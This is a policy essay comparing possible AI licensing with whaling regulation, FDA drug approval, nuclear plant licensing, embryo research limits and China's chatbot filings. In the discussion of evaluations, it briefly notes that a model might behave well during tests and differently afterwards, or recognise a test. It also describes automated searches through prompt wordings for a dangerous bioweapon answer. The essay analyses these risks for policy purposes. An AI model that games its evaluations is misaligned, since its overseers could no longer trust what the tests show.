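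That comparison makes the moratorium look more effective than it was, because the figure of 38,000 is an average that includes years when the industry was much larger than in 1982. By the time of the vote, the IWC had protected some species and cut the limits for others, and whalers had few large whales left to hunt. In the North Pacific, commercial hunting of fin whales stopped in 1976, and the Institute of Cetacean Research, the Japanese body that ran the research hunts, measures their recovery from that year. Foreign observers had also ended the worst of the Soviet fraud before the moratorium began.

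Demand was falling too. About 350 Norwegian boats hunted whales in the 1950s, newsinenglish.no reports, but only ten did in 2025. Norwegian whalers now catch about a quarter of their quota, so something other than the quota is limiting the catch. In Iceland, poor demand was one reason the 2024 and 2025 hunts were cancelled, according to the South China Morning Post's *Iceland resumes whale hunt amid protest* (2026). The moratorium may have caused some of this decline, because companies have little reason to build whaling ships or find customers for whale products when most countries no longer allow whaling. But people had already found substitutes for whale oil, and many had lost their taste for the meat.

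The moratorium probably did more to keep large-scale whaling from returning than to end it. Antarctic humpback and fin whales have increased quickly since the late 1990s, according to the Institute of Cetacean Research. Under the old system, each recovery would have led to new quota proposals and new disputes over the evidence. A zero limit was also easier to check, since a member without an exemption could not justify having a commercial whaling fleet at sea.

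In Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026), Clare Perry of the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that the ban had "literally saved the great whales from extinction". This seems too strong, given the earlier protections. Peter Bridgewater, a former IWC chairman, and three co-authors went too far the other way in *Nature* in 2024 by calling for the IWC to be dismantled because it had achieved so little in four decades. Hovden, in *International Whaling*, prefers regulated commercial hunting of abundant stocks, partly to give whaling countries a reason to stay in the IWC. Japan's departure is good evidence for that argument. But given the Soviet experience, such a scheme would need inspectors whom the whaling countries did not control.

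### Research exemptions, exits and inspection in AI

An AI licensing law would probably exempt some research, and a developer could use the exemption much as Japan used special permits. Suppose the law lets a company train a model above the compute threshold without a licence if the purpose is safety research. The company trains a very large model, publishes two papers about it and then uses the model to write software for sale. An authority could apply the Court's test by asking what the experiments were meant to discover and whether they needed a model that large. The authority, not the company, would have to decide whether the exemption applied, and it would have to do so before training began, because an adverse judgment nine years later would be of little use.

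The right to leave is also likely to matter for a treaty on AI, which would need the countries with the leading developers. Like Japan, those countries could threaten to withdraw if the rules became too strict. American pressure worked on Japan in the 1980s because Japan wanted something from the United States that was more valuable than whales. Probably no country has that much influence over the United States or China.

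Self-policing would be hard for outsiders to check in both whaling and AI development. In a report on Norway, the Animal Welfare Institute, which campaigns against whaling, accuses the country of dropping most of its monitoring of whalers and refusing to give data to the IWC. Without those data, outsiders cannot easily check the hunt. It would be even harder for them to check what an AI company does with a model inside its own offices.

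A temporary halt to AI training could also last much longer than planned. The whaling moratorium was due for review by 1990, but ending it required a new vote. If legislators want a pause to be temporary, they should set an expiry date and require a vote to extend it. Those who fear that developers would wait out the pause will prefer the whaling rule, which keeps a ban in place until a vote ends it.

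The whaling moratorium is weak evidence about whether governments would stop a fast-growing industry such as AI. By 1982 whaling was a small and shrinking industry, and most of the countries that voted to stop it gave up little or nothing. AI companies and their governments expect their industry to grow enormously, and many countries without a frontier developer still want to use the models. The better comparison is with the 1950s and early 1960s, when whaling was still profitable and the IWC repeatedly set aside its scientists' advice.

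AI models are also easy to copy. Whalers who want more meat have to kill another whale, so an authority that starts enforcing a limit late can still save the remaining whales, and the stock may recover. Once a developer has published a model's weights, enforcement cannot recall the copies. The whaling regime could make serious mistakes for decades and still correct them for most species, but an AI regime might not be able to correct its mistakes.

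AI should be easier to control than whaling in one respect. Only a few companies can train frontier models, and they need large numbers of specialised chips, whereas a Norwegian fisherman can hunt minke whales from a fairly small boat. But Antarctic whaling had few operators too, and the Soviet Union still hid much of its catch while the only inspectors on board were its own.

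## Drug approval

Until 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without government approval. The first federal drug law, passed in 1906, banned impure drugs and false labels, but the government had to prove its case in court after the product was on sale. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes a former shirt salesman who promoted an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. The jury found in his favour even though the government presented the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it. Then a Tennessee company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine containing a chemical relative of antifreeze. It killed 107 people, many of them children.

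The U.S. Congress (1938) responded with a law that required companies to apply before they sold a new drug. The application had to contain the company's safety tests, the ingredients, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. It took effect automatically on the sixtieth day after filing unless the FDA refused it or postponed the date, which could be no later than the 180th day. The FDA could refuse a drug because the tests were poor, or because it had too little information to tell whether the drug was safe. The company therefore had to prove that the drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the FDA did not act in time, the company could sell the drug anyway, just as the bar owner can open if the town council does not respond.

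The 1938 law worked in the case that led Congress to change it. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, used it to keep thalidomide off the American market, while in Western Europe thousands of mothers who had taken the sleeping pill gave birth to malformed babies. But some American doctors had received the drug for experiments, which the law barely regulated. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on a different problem, expensive new drugs sold with exaggerated claims. The alarm over thalidomide probably got his reforms passed.

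Under the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, a company may not sell a new drug until the FDA has approved it. The agency has 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, but the company can no longer sell the drug just because the agency misses that deadline. The company must also provide "substantial evidence" that the drug has the effects claimed on its label, which the law defines as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. The amendments let the government set conditions for experiments on people, such as requiring animal tests first, and withdraw an approval when new evidence turns up. If a drug is an imminent hazard, the government can suspend the approval before holding a hearing.

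### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. It must apply to the FDA before giving the drug to people, and the agency has 30 days to review the plan. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, explains that the agency can impose a "clinical hold" if, for example, the volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, though such holds are rare.

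By the FDA's rough figures, 70 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through Phase 1, about 23 get through Phase 2, and six or seven get through Phase 3. In Phase 1, 20 to 100 people take the drug for several months so that researchers can find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and provides more data on side effects. Phase 3 trials have 300 to 3,000 patients, last one to four years and measure whether the drug helps. The company does not need a new licence for each phase, but it must report new study plans and serious side effects to the FDA, which can stop a trial that looks unsafe.

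The company then applies for permission to sell the drug, normally with data from two large controlled trials. The agency can refuse to review an incomplete application, according to the FDA's *Step 4*. If the application is complete, doctors, statisticians and pharmacologists each review their part of it over six to ten months. Inspectors visit the trial sites to look for fabricated or missing data. A senior official makes the decision, sometimes after a public meeting of outside experts. The agency and the company also agree on the wording of the label. The FDA can also ask for more studies.

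Clinical trials screen out most of the bad drugs before the FDA reviews an application, and they account for most of the cost. FDA figures for applications filed in fiscal year 2024 show that the agency approved 68 percent of standard applications and 76 percent of priority applications in the first round of review.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve a drug it should have refused, or refuse or delay one it should have approved. Suppose ten companies each apply to sell a drug in the same year. Eight of the drugs work, and each would save 500 lives a year. The other two would each kill 1,000 people before doctors noticed the harm. A quick review catches one of the harmful drugs. Another year of testing would catch the second and save 1,000 lives, but 4,000 people would die because the eight good drugs were delayed, so the quick review is better. If each harmful drug would kill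 10,000 people, the extra year of testing would be better.

The public sees the harm from allowing a dangerous drug much more clearly than the harm from delaying a good one. The mother of a six-year-old girl killed by Elixir Sulfanilamide wrote to President Roosevelt about her grief, but a mother whose child dies while a good drug waits for approval may never learn that the drug exists. A regulator that responds to complaints will therefore tend to be too cautious. Supporters of licensing frontier AI could reply that the harm from allowing a dangerous system has no obvious upper limit, and that this matters more than how often the error occurs.

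### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the harm the second error had done since 1962. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with an active chemical not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a model that predicted new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole drop to the new law.

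Having fewer new drugs would benefit patients if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors and patients would find out within about four years whether a drug worked, and buy less of it if it did not. But new drugs from 1960 to 1962 had on average 8.3 percent of their markets one year after launch and the same share three years later, and their prices fell only slightly compared with those of older drugs. He concluded that people had wasted very little money on ineffective drugs. He weighed the small saving from avoiding this waste against the value of the drugs that never appeared, and estimated a net loss to patients of about $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

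Peltzman also compared the market's judgement with that of experts. Of the drugs it had evaluated, the American Medical Association doubted the effectiveness or value of 16 of the 80 from 1960 to 1962, but only 9 of the 94 from 1964 to 1970. The decline suggests that the law worked, but Peltzman argued that the money wasted on such drugs had fallen only in proportion to the benefits of new drugs overall, and that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have done about as well.

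The study has serious gaps. It leaves out drug safety, which Peltzman treated elsewhere, so it does not count any deaths that the stricter rules for trials prevented. Its model uses only 15 years of data, and thalidomide might have made companies more cautious even without a new law. Peltzman did compare the United States with Britain, where companies had seen the same disaster. American companies went from introducing 13 percent more new drugs than British ones to about half as many. That suggests a loss of a little over half of new drugs, compared with about two-thirds in his model for the same years. However, he argued that the American law had discouraged British companies too.

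The weakest step in Peltzman's argument is the assumption that people learn quickly whether a drug works. Many illnesses get better by themselves, so a useless pill can keep a good reputation for decades, which is why researchers need control groups. Steven Galson, who ran the FDA's drug centre, told Meadows that many drugs sold before 1962 were ineffective for their labelled uses. He was defending his own agency, but Peltzman's sales figures would not have shown that a drug was useless if doctors still trusted it. The 1962 law very probably reduced the number of new drugs, but whether patients lost overall is much less certain.

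### Faster reviews and later withdrawals

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for quicker reviews, which raises concerns about regulatory capture. The agency increased its reviewing staff by 60 percent and aimed by 2002 to review all new drugs within ten months. According to the GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (2020), it aims to decide four months sooner on drugs that promise a significant improvement for a serious disease. Since 1992 it has also had a formal "accelerated approval" programme, which lets a company win approval by showing, for example, that a cancer drug shrinks tumours, but requires it to confirm later that patients benefit.

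Fast approval can be very beneficial in an emergency. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits for health and the wider economy.

If faster reviews had let in many more dangerous drugs, we would expect the FDA to have withdrawn more of them. Withdrawals are uncommon. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* cites a withdrawal rate of under 2 percent for drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011. In Canada, *How safe are new drugs?* found that 4.2 percent of new drugs approved from 1990 to 2009 were later withdrawn for safety reasons, with no change over the period. But a steady rate could hide opposite trends. Canadian reports of side effects rose about seven and a half times as fast as prescriptions between 1998 and 2011, so officials may have become better at spotting dangerous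 drugs after approval while becoming worse at stopping them before it.

Evidence on priority review is mixed. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, which covers American drugs for rare diseases from 1999 to 2018, found more serious safety problems among those that had received priority review. When the researchers took other factors into account, long-term use and a severe warning on the original label were clear predictors of these problems, but priority review was not.

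Conditions that a company must meet after approval are harder to enforce than those it must meet before. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, but had completed only 26 when researchers checked five years later. Once its drug is on the market, a company has less reason to hurry. An AI authority that allowed a model's release on the promise of later safety research would have the same problem.

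### An FDA for AI

The figure on follow-up studies comes from *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), which examines whether the drug approval system would suit frontier models. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA. He and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to run tests before a step such as release, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step.

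Drug approval needs both required tests and a regulator with a veto. A law that requires tests but gives nobody a veto is a disclosure rule, like President Biden's 2023 order that AI developers report certain test results. If the regulator has a veto but no tests are required, the veto only makes it harder for companies to enter the market. Together, the two make companies test more than they otherwise would, and to the regulator's standards. Drug companies also earn more from new products than old ones, so even a rich company wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug. AI developers replace their models often, so they might have the same reason to cooperate with a regulator.

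According to the authors, the system works for drugs because a molecule is easy to define and its maker is easy to find. Researchers know many of the likely harms, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. Clinical trials involve hospitals, funding agencies and outside scientists, so a company could hardly run one in secret. It would also struggle to sell an unapproved drug on a large scale, because insurers would not pay for it.

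Frontier AI fits this description badly. A molecule stays the same after approval, but a customer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear how much change makes it a new product. Evidence about one version may not apply to the next. The company that offers a model to the public may not have built it, and may know too little to test it properly. Unlike a failed drug, an unreleased model could still do harm if someone stole it. For this reason, Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs and data centres as well.

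They consider risk measurement and enforcement the most important difficulties. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to many of the possible harms from AI, and there may be harms that nobody has imagined. Financial regulators made a similar mistake before the 2008 crisis, when their stress tests of lenders did not include a bad enough fall in house prices. A model might also learn in training to behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

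Enforcement depends on knowing who is training what. Carpenter and Ezell think large training runs may be detectable because they use so much computing power, which data centre owners could report. The high cost might also keep the number of developers small enough to supervise. But cheaper training methods could spread development among many small groups, and developers could move to countries with weaker rules.

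An AI regulator would need institutions that drug and bank regulators already have. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks have departments that deal with them. Doctors control who gets a prescription drug, and injured patients can sue. AI would need standard tests, inspectors with access to the models, a system for reporting incidents and some agreement between countries on minimum rules. Carpenter and Ezell suggest starting with lighter measures, such as registration and reporting, and learning from them. They point out that drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and that competition between countries did not ruin it. Europe began with looser rules and moved towards the American standard.

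They also admit the main objection to this gradual approach, that the worst harms could arrive before regulators have finished learning. They do not recommend for or against an FDA for AI, and say the obstacles might be temporary. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable and calls for "earnest consideration" of approval regulation, but it also lists preparations that governments should make first.

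### AI evaluations as clinical trials

The FDA already licenses one kind of AI, software that works as a medical device, and its record is a warning. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every such device the agency had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 had a link to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time, and three had studies of outcomes such as death, illness or return to hospital. One cause is that a company can often get clearance by showing that its device resembles an earlier one. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked the public how it should evaluate devices based on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, before and after they go on sale. Licensing frontier models is likely to be harder, because they have thousands of uses and even an experienced regulator has not settled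 how to evaluate generative AI in one field.

Researchers use clinical trials to predict how a drug will affect people outside the trial. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has only about a 5 percent chance of including no such case. Such predictions work because later patients are reasonably similar to those in the trial, and because a patient's body does not deliberately counteract the drug.

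Suppose a tester asks a model 3,000 questions about making a biological weapon, and it refuses every time. If one wording in 100,000 would get a dangerous answer, the tester had about a 3 percent chance of finding one. An attacker whose software tries a million wordings will almost certainly find one and can then share it with others. The test is therefore a poor guide to how the model will withstand an attack, though it gives a fair idea of how the model treats ordinary users.

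Most trials of a drug's benefits also have a control group. For an AI model, the equivalent question is how much more harm people can do with it than without it. Testers could give half of a group of volunteers the model and the other half only a search engine, then ask both halves to plan a harmless task that needs the same skills as a dangerous one. This would be much closer to a Phase 3 trial than a list of questions is, but it would still measure a stand-in for the real harm, as tumour shrinkage is a stand-in for survival.

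AI testers have some advantages over drug researchers. They can run the same model millions of times, try to provoke its worst behaviour without hurting a patient, and sometimes examine its internal calculations. Finding that a model can help an amateur make a weapon is strong grounds for refusing a licence, but finding nothing is much weaker grounds for granting one, since the testers may have missed the right question or the model may have recognised the test.

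Present evaluations are therefore closer to the animal studies and Phase 1 trials that come before wider testing of a drug. The proposed MONITOR Act would require advanced models in the United States to be approved before release. An authority with that power could use evaluations to decide whether a model was ready for wider testing. It could first allow the developer to offer the model to a few thousand monitored users, and extend the licence if nothing went wrong. That could work for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but not for an open-weight model, because nobody could recall it.

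## Nuclear reactors and embryo research

AI developers would need a training licence before they start training a model. Similarly, an American power company may not build a nuclear reactor until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency for civilian nuclear safety, allows it. British scientists also need a licence before they begin an experiment on a human embryo. A drug company, by contrast, can invent a medicine without asking the FDA, and needs the agency's permission only when it wants to give the medicine to people.

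### A permit to build and a licence to run

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes two ways to license a reactor. Under the older one, which almost every American reactor has followed, a company first applies for a construction permit by submitting a preliminary design, a study of the environmental effects and information about its finances. The permit lets the company build the plant but not run it. Near the end of construction, the company submits the final design and applies for an operating licence.

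A company could therefore start building before it had finished the design, and the NRC could take account of anything engineers learned in the meantime. But the company could spend billions of dollars on a plant and then fail to get the operating licence.

Money already spent on building a plant makes it harder for a regulator to refuse a licence. Suppose a plant will cost $5 billion to build, will produce electricity worth $6 billion after running costs, and carries a risk of accidents that the regulator counts as a $2 billion cost. Before construction, the regulator should refuse, because the plant would leave society $1 billion worse off. Once the plant is finished, the $5 billion is gone whether it opens or not. Opening it would then gain society $4 billion, so the regulator should approve it, even though its view of the risk hasn't changed.

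Under American law, the amount a company has spent is not supposed to affect the decision. The NRC must find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" for the public. The Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, was a test of how well this works.

### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company ordered the Shoreham reactor in 1967. According to the Long Island Power Authority's *Shoreham Nuclear Plant Construction Completed*, the cost rose from an estimated $65 million to nearly $5.5 billion. The company finished the plant in 1984, ten years late. The plant had many problems, including a fault in its emergency diesel generators, which other plants had also bought.

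The rules also changed during construction. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the NRC began to require detailed plans for evacuating people near a reactor, and it expected state and local governments to take part. In 1983 Suffolk County, where Shoreham stood, decided that no plan could work, and New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, agreed. Long Island is narrow, and people living east of the plant would have had to drive past it to leave by road.

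The company tested the reactor at 5 percent of its power, but the NRC would not grant a full licence without an approved evacuation plan. In October 1987 the NRC dropped the rule that state and local governments had to participate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*. The company could then write its own plan, and the NRC would assume that officials would help in a real emergency.

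New York then tried harder to close the plant. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported a settlement that would give the company a large tax write-off and let it refinance $2 billion of debt, along with an agreement on electricity rates. But the company said it would keep seeking the full licence until both sides had signed the final papers. In February 1989 it agreed to hand the plant to a state agency for one dollar. The NRC granted the full licence anyway on 21 April, according to *Best of the Nuclear Power Boondoggles*, an account by the campaign group NIRS. The company shut Shoreham for good that June, before the plant had sold any electricity. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74* says dismantling it cost nearly another $1 billion.

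The NRC had a reasonable argument for changing its rule, since otherwise a county could veto any reactor by refusing to plan for an accident. But it made the change three years after the company finished the plant, and the billions already spent probably influenced the decision. Richard Kessel, a New York official who later ran the Long Island Power Authority, told the Long Island Press that the plant would have operated commercially if the state had not made its deal. New York stopped Shoreham by taking it over, and taxpayers and electricity customers bore much of the loss.

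### The combined licence

In 1989 the NRC introduced a combined licence, which covers both building and operating a reactor. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, says this was a response to companies' fear that they would invest heavily in a plant and then be unable to open it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) settles most questions early in the licensing process. It can certify a manufacturer's standard design, and it can approve a power company's site years before the company chooses a reactor. The combined licence then lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass. Before the company loads the fuel, the NRC checks the results against that list to decide whether the company has built what it promised. By then, it has already decided that the design is safe enough.

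This works best if the company does not need to change the design. At Vogtle, a plant in Georgia, builders had to get approval for many changes during construction. POWER Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC now suggests some of these "may not have been important to safety". The American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* says the two new Vogtle reactors, which opened in 2023 and 2024, are the only ones to have started operating under the 1989 process. In South Carolina, two utilities held combined licences for a similar pair of reactors, which protected them against a late refusal, but the project was badly run and they abandoned it half-built in 2017, after spending about $9 billion.

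### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

A third, optional route called Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Congress called for it in a 2019 law. The older rules were written for large reactors cooled by ordinary water. Part 53 also suits other designs, sets requirements according to risk and lets developers complete licensing in stages.

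In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. In July 2026 the agency proposed a much broader overhaul of the two older routes. It would narrow the legal meaning of "construction" to work that could affect safety. A company could then start on other parts of a plant once the NRC had accepted its application for review, without waiting for the permit. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that the whole package could save the NRC and the industry up to $1.86 billion. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commissioners to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

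Earlier building would save time, but it would also let companies spend more money before the NRC decides, which was part of the problem at Shoreham. The problem grows with how much they build, since a company that has put up only a turbine hall has much less to lose than one with a finished reactor.

In October the NRC also finalised a rule that lets applicants use test data from demonstration reactors authorised by the Energy Department or the Department of War (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). This could spare the NRC from repeating another agency's work. But both departments want new reactors, so the NRC will need to treat their evidence as sceptically as it would a company's. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) warns that the reforms must not weaken public confidence in the NRC's independence.

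### Regulation and the cost of reactors

Opponents of AI licensing often argue that regulators made nuclear power too expensive, and the evidence partly supports them. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) used five decades of American data to study which parts of a plant had become more expensive, and why. Later plants of a given design cost more than the first, although costs normally fall as builders gain practice. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than from reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Workers at recent plants were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

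These figures do not show how much regulation is to blame. Some soft costs come from poor management and others from engineers redoing work after a rule changes or crews waiting for an inspection, but an accountant would record both kinds as labour.

Local politics may also affect the cost of building a reactor. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in places with stronger environmental attitudes and policies, while coal plants did not. Opponents of a reactor can use hearings and lawsuits to delay it, so complying with the same federal rules may cost more in one county than in another. The paper describes this evidence as "suggestive", and a firmer test would need larger samples and a direct measure of local opposition.

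Industry observers disagree too. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* attributes recent overruns to heavy regulation, design choices and mismanagement. Reuters Events' *US one-step license gains rely on comprehensive build plan* quotes an industry observer named Bell, who said the biggest problems at the first combined-licence projects had "little or nothing to do with" the licensing process. Bell blamed unfinished designs and unreliable suppliers. Regulation probably raised the cost of American reactors substantially, particularly when the rules changed during construction. But removing it would not have made them cheap, and cutting paperwork now will not increase the supply of skilled workers such as welders.

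### Embryo research in Britain

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which an egg is fertilised outside the body, was born in England in 1978. Four years later the British government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules for the new science. It reported in 1984, and Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990.

Under the Act, nobody may create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). A research licence covers one project in one place, under one responsible person, for up to three years. The scientists must show that the project has a purpose listed in the law, such as understanding miscarriage, and that it needs human embryos. Inspectors visit the laboratory and check its records, and the HFEA can take the licence away. Working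 without a licence can lead to two years in prison.

The HFEA cannot license anyone to keep an embryo past the legal limit, which it gives as 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. The streak is a line of cells that marks where the body's axis will form, and once it has appeared the embryo can normally no longer split into twins. A scientist who breaks the limit can go to prison for ten years.

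Warnock's committee could not agree on when a human life begins to matter morally, and no experiment could have settled the question. A limit set at the first sign of pain or awareness would have led to constant arguments about the evidence. A limit in days is easier to check, because an inspector needs only the date on which an experiment began. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes Warnock's explanation that "everyone can count up to 14", and that everyone can keep and examine records.

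### How the 14-day limit has held

For most of its history, the 14-day limit stopped nobody, because scientists could not keep human embryos alive in a laboratory for more than about seven days (Greely, 2022, *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*). In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York reached 12 or 13 days and ended their experiments because of the rule. Scientists soon began asking for a longer limit.

Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics in Oslo, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that she suspects the limit was never much of a moral constraint, only a signal to the public that some things were off limits when they were impossible anyway. That is a fair description of the first 25 years, but for the past ten the limit has prevented experiments that scientists badly want to do, and it is still the law.

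Pressure to relax the 14-day limit on embryo research has grown steadily. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many countries follow, stopped recommending a fixed limit and proposed reviewing longer experiments case by case, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed* (2021). In 2024 the HFEA recommended letting scientists apply to grow embryos for up to 28 days. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* explains that Parliament would have to change both the number of days and the reference to the primitive streak in the law.

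Scientists chose 28 days because they know little about the two weeks after day 14, when the spinal cord and several organs begin to form. For later stages, they can study tissue donated after miscarriages and abortions. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an influential British ethics body, proposed an upper limit of 30 days in *Policy options for the future of the 14-day rule*. The two extra days would give scientists a better chance of seeing the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Scientists would also have to justify a specific limit for each project, which the HFEA would enforce as a condition of the licence.

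The Nuffield Council's working group also considered 56 days, but found less public support for it. *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, includes an objection from the American bioethicist Ben Hurlbut. He accepts that longer experiments would probably produce discoveries, but says the same is true of some experiments on living people that society rightly forbids. A limit does little to restrain research if it moves whenever it prevents something useful. But Parliament chose 14 days based on what was known in 1990, and changing the number by a public vote would be more honest than creating an exemption that nobody noticed.

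### Embryos that the law did not foresee

The 1990 Act originally defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". Scientists clone an embryo by putting the nucleus of a body cell into an emptied egg, without fertilisation. An anti-abortion group argued in court that the Act therefore did not cover cloned embryos, and won in November 2001. Within weeks Parliament passed an emergency law against placing a cloned embryo in a woman. Higher courts then reversed the ruling because Parliament had clearly meant the Act to cover all human embryos. Parliament rewrote the definition in 2008.

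The amended Act is harder to apply to embryo models. Scientists make these from stem cells, which can turn into many kinds of tissue and, under the right conditions, arrange themselves much as an embryo's cells do. In 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel described a model, made without egg or sperm, that resembled a 14-day human embryo. The Act covers a "live human embryo" and any egg undergoing a process that could produce one. A model does not start as an egg, and nobody has shown that one could become a baby, so lawyers generally treat models as outside the Act.

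A British laboratory can therefore grow an embryo model past the equivalent of day 14 without a research licence from the HFEA. In 2024 a group of British scientists, lawyers and ethicists published a voluntary code for this work. This arrangement will look stranger as the models improve, because a scientist could go to prison for studying a 15-day embryo while another could legally study a close copy.

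### Before training or before release

An authority that licensed only the release of AI systems would be in the NRC's position after 1984. By the time it decided, the developer would have spent perhaps a billion dollars on training, and its investors and customers would be waiting. If training required a licence, the authority could refuse before the developer spent that money.

An AI licensing scheme could also borrow from the combined licence for nuclear reactors. Before training began, the developer and the authority would agree on the tests that the model had to pass for release. The developer would know what to aim for, and the authority would have committed to the tests before it came under pressure. However, unlike a finished reactor, which an inspector can compare with its drawings, a model has no plan that shows what it will be able to do. If it turned out to have an unexpected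 ability, the authority would need to add tests, and the developer would again face a late refusal.

Refusing permission also achieves less with a model than with a reactor. Shoreham was harmless once workers had removed the fuel, but thieves or the developer's own staff could still misuse an unreleased model. The developer can often retrain a refused model and apply again, so a refusal is not a complete loss.

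The time scales are also very different. A reactor takes years to build and may run for 60 years, so a two-year review is tolerable, but a frontier model would be obsolete by the end of one. If the authority had to approve every change to the training plan, as the NRC did with many changes at Vogtle, developers would spend much of their time waiting.

The embryo rules give more reason to think that research itself can be licensed. The HFEA needs to know who is doing the work, where, for what purpose and when they will stop, but it does not need to predict what they will discover. A training licence could similarly name points at which the developer must pause to test the model. Parliament also set its limit when no scientist could reach it, so the limit stopped no existing experiments. Legislators might find it easier to restrict a kind of AI training that no company has started than one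 that already earns money.

An embryo develops on a known timetable, so it reaches roughly the same stage by day 14 in every laboratory. The same amount of training can give AI models very different abilities, which makes it harder to choose a legal threshold for AI. Embryo models also show the risk of defining a licensed activity by the method used, since an AI developer might find another way to make an equally capable model.

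The consequences of a breach differ even more. A scientist who kept an embryo for 15 days would commit a serious crime but endanger nobody outside the laboratory, and would probably make no money from it. An AI company could gain a great deal by training past its limit, and the resulting model might harm people with no connection to the company. Annual inspections and the threat of prison may be enough for a few embryology laboratories, but an AI authority would probably have to monitor training as it happens.

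## Approval of generative AI services in China and India

A company in China generally needs government clearance before it offers a chatbot to the public, but it does not need a licence to train the model. The rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven central government bodies issued jointly and which took effect on 15 August 2023. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship.

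### A filing that works as a licence

The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including services that other companies access through a programming interface. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without applying for approval.

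Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures do not define the phrase, but a chatbot that anyone can ask about politics is an obvious case.

In practice, China's filing requirement works as a release licence, because officials examine a generative model before its launch and can keep it off the market by not accepting the filing. The written rules make filing closer to a notification. Article 17 refers to China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which let a company file up to ten working days after its service starts.

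The rules also affect training, even though nobody needs permission to train a model. A provider must use training data from lawful sources and get people's consent to use their personal information, and inspectors can ask it to explain where the data came from. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies block it.

### The test

The measures set no pass mark. The current pass mark is in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but one of its stated purposes is to support the filing process. Companies that take the test helped to draft the standard, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax.

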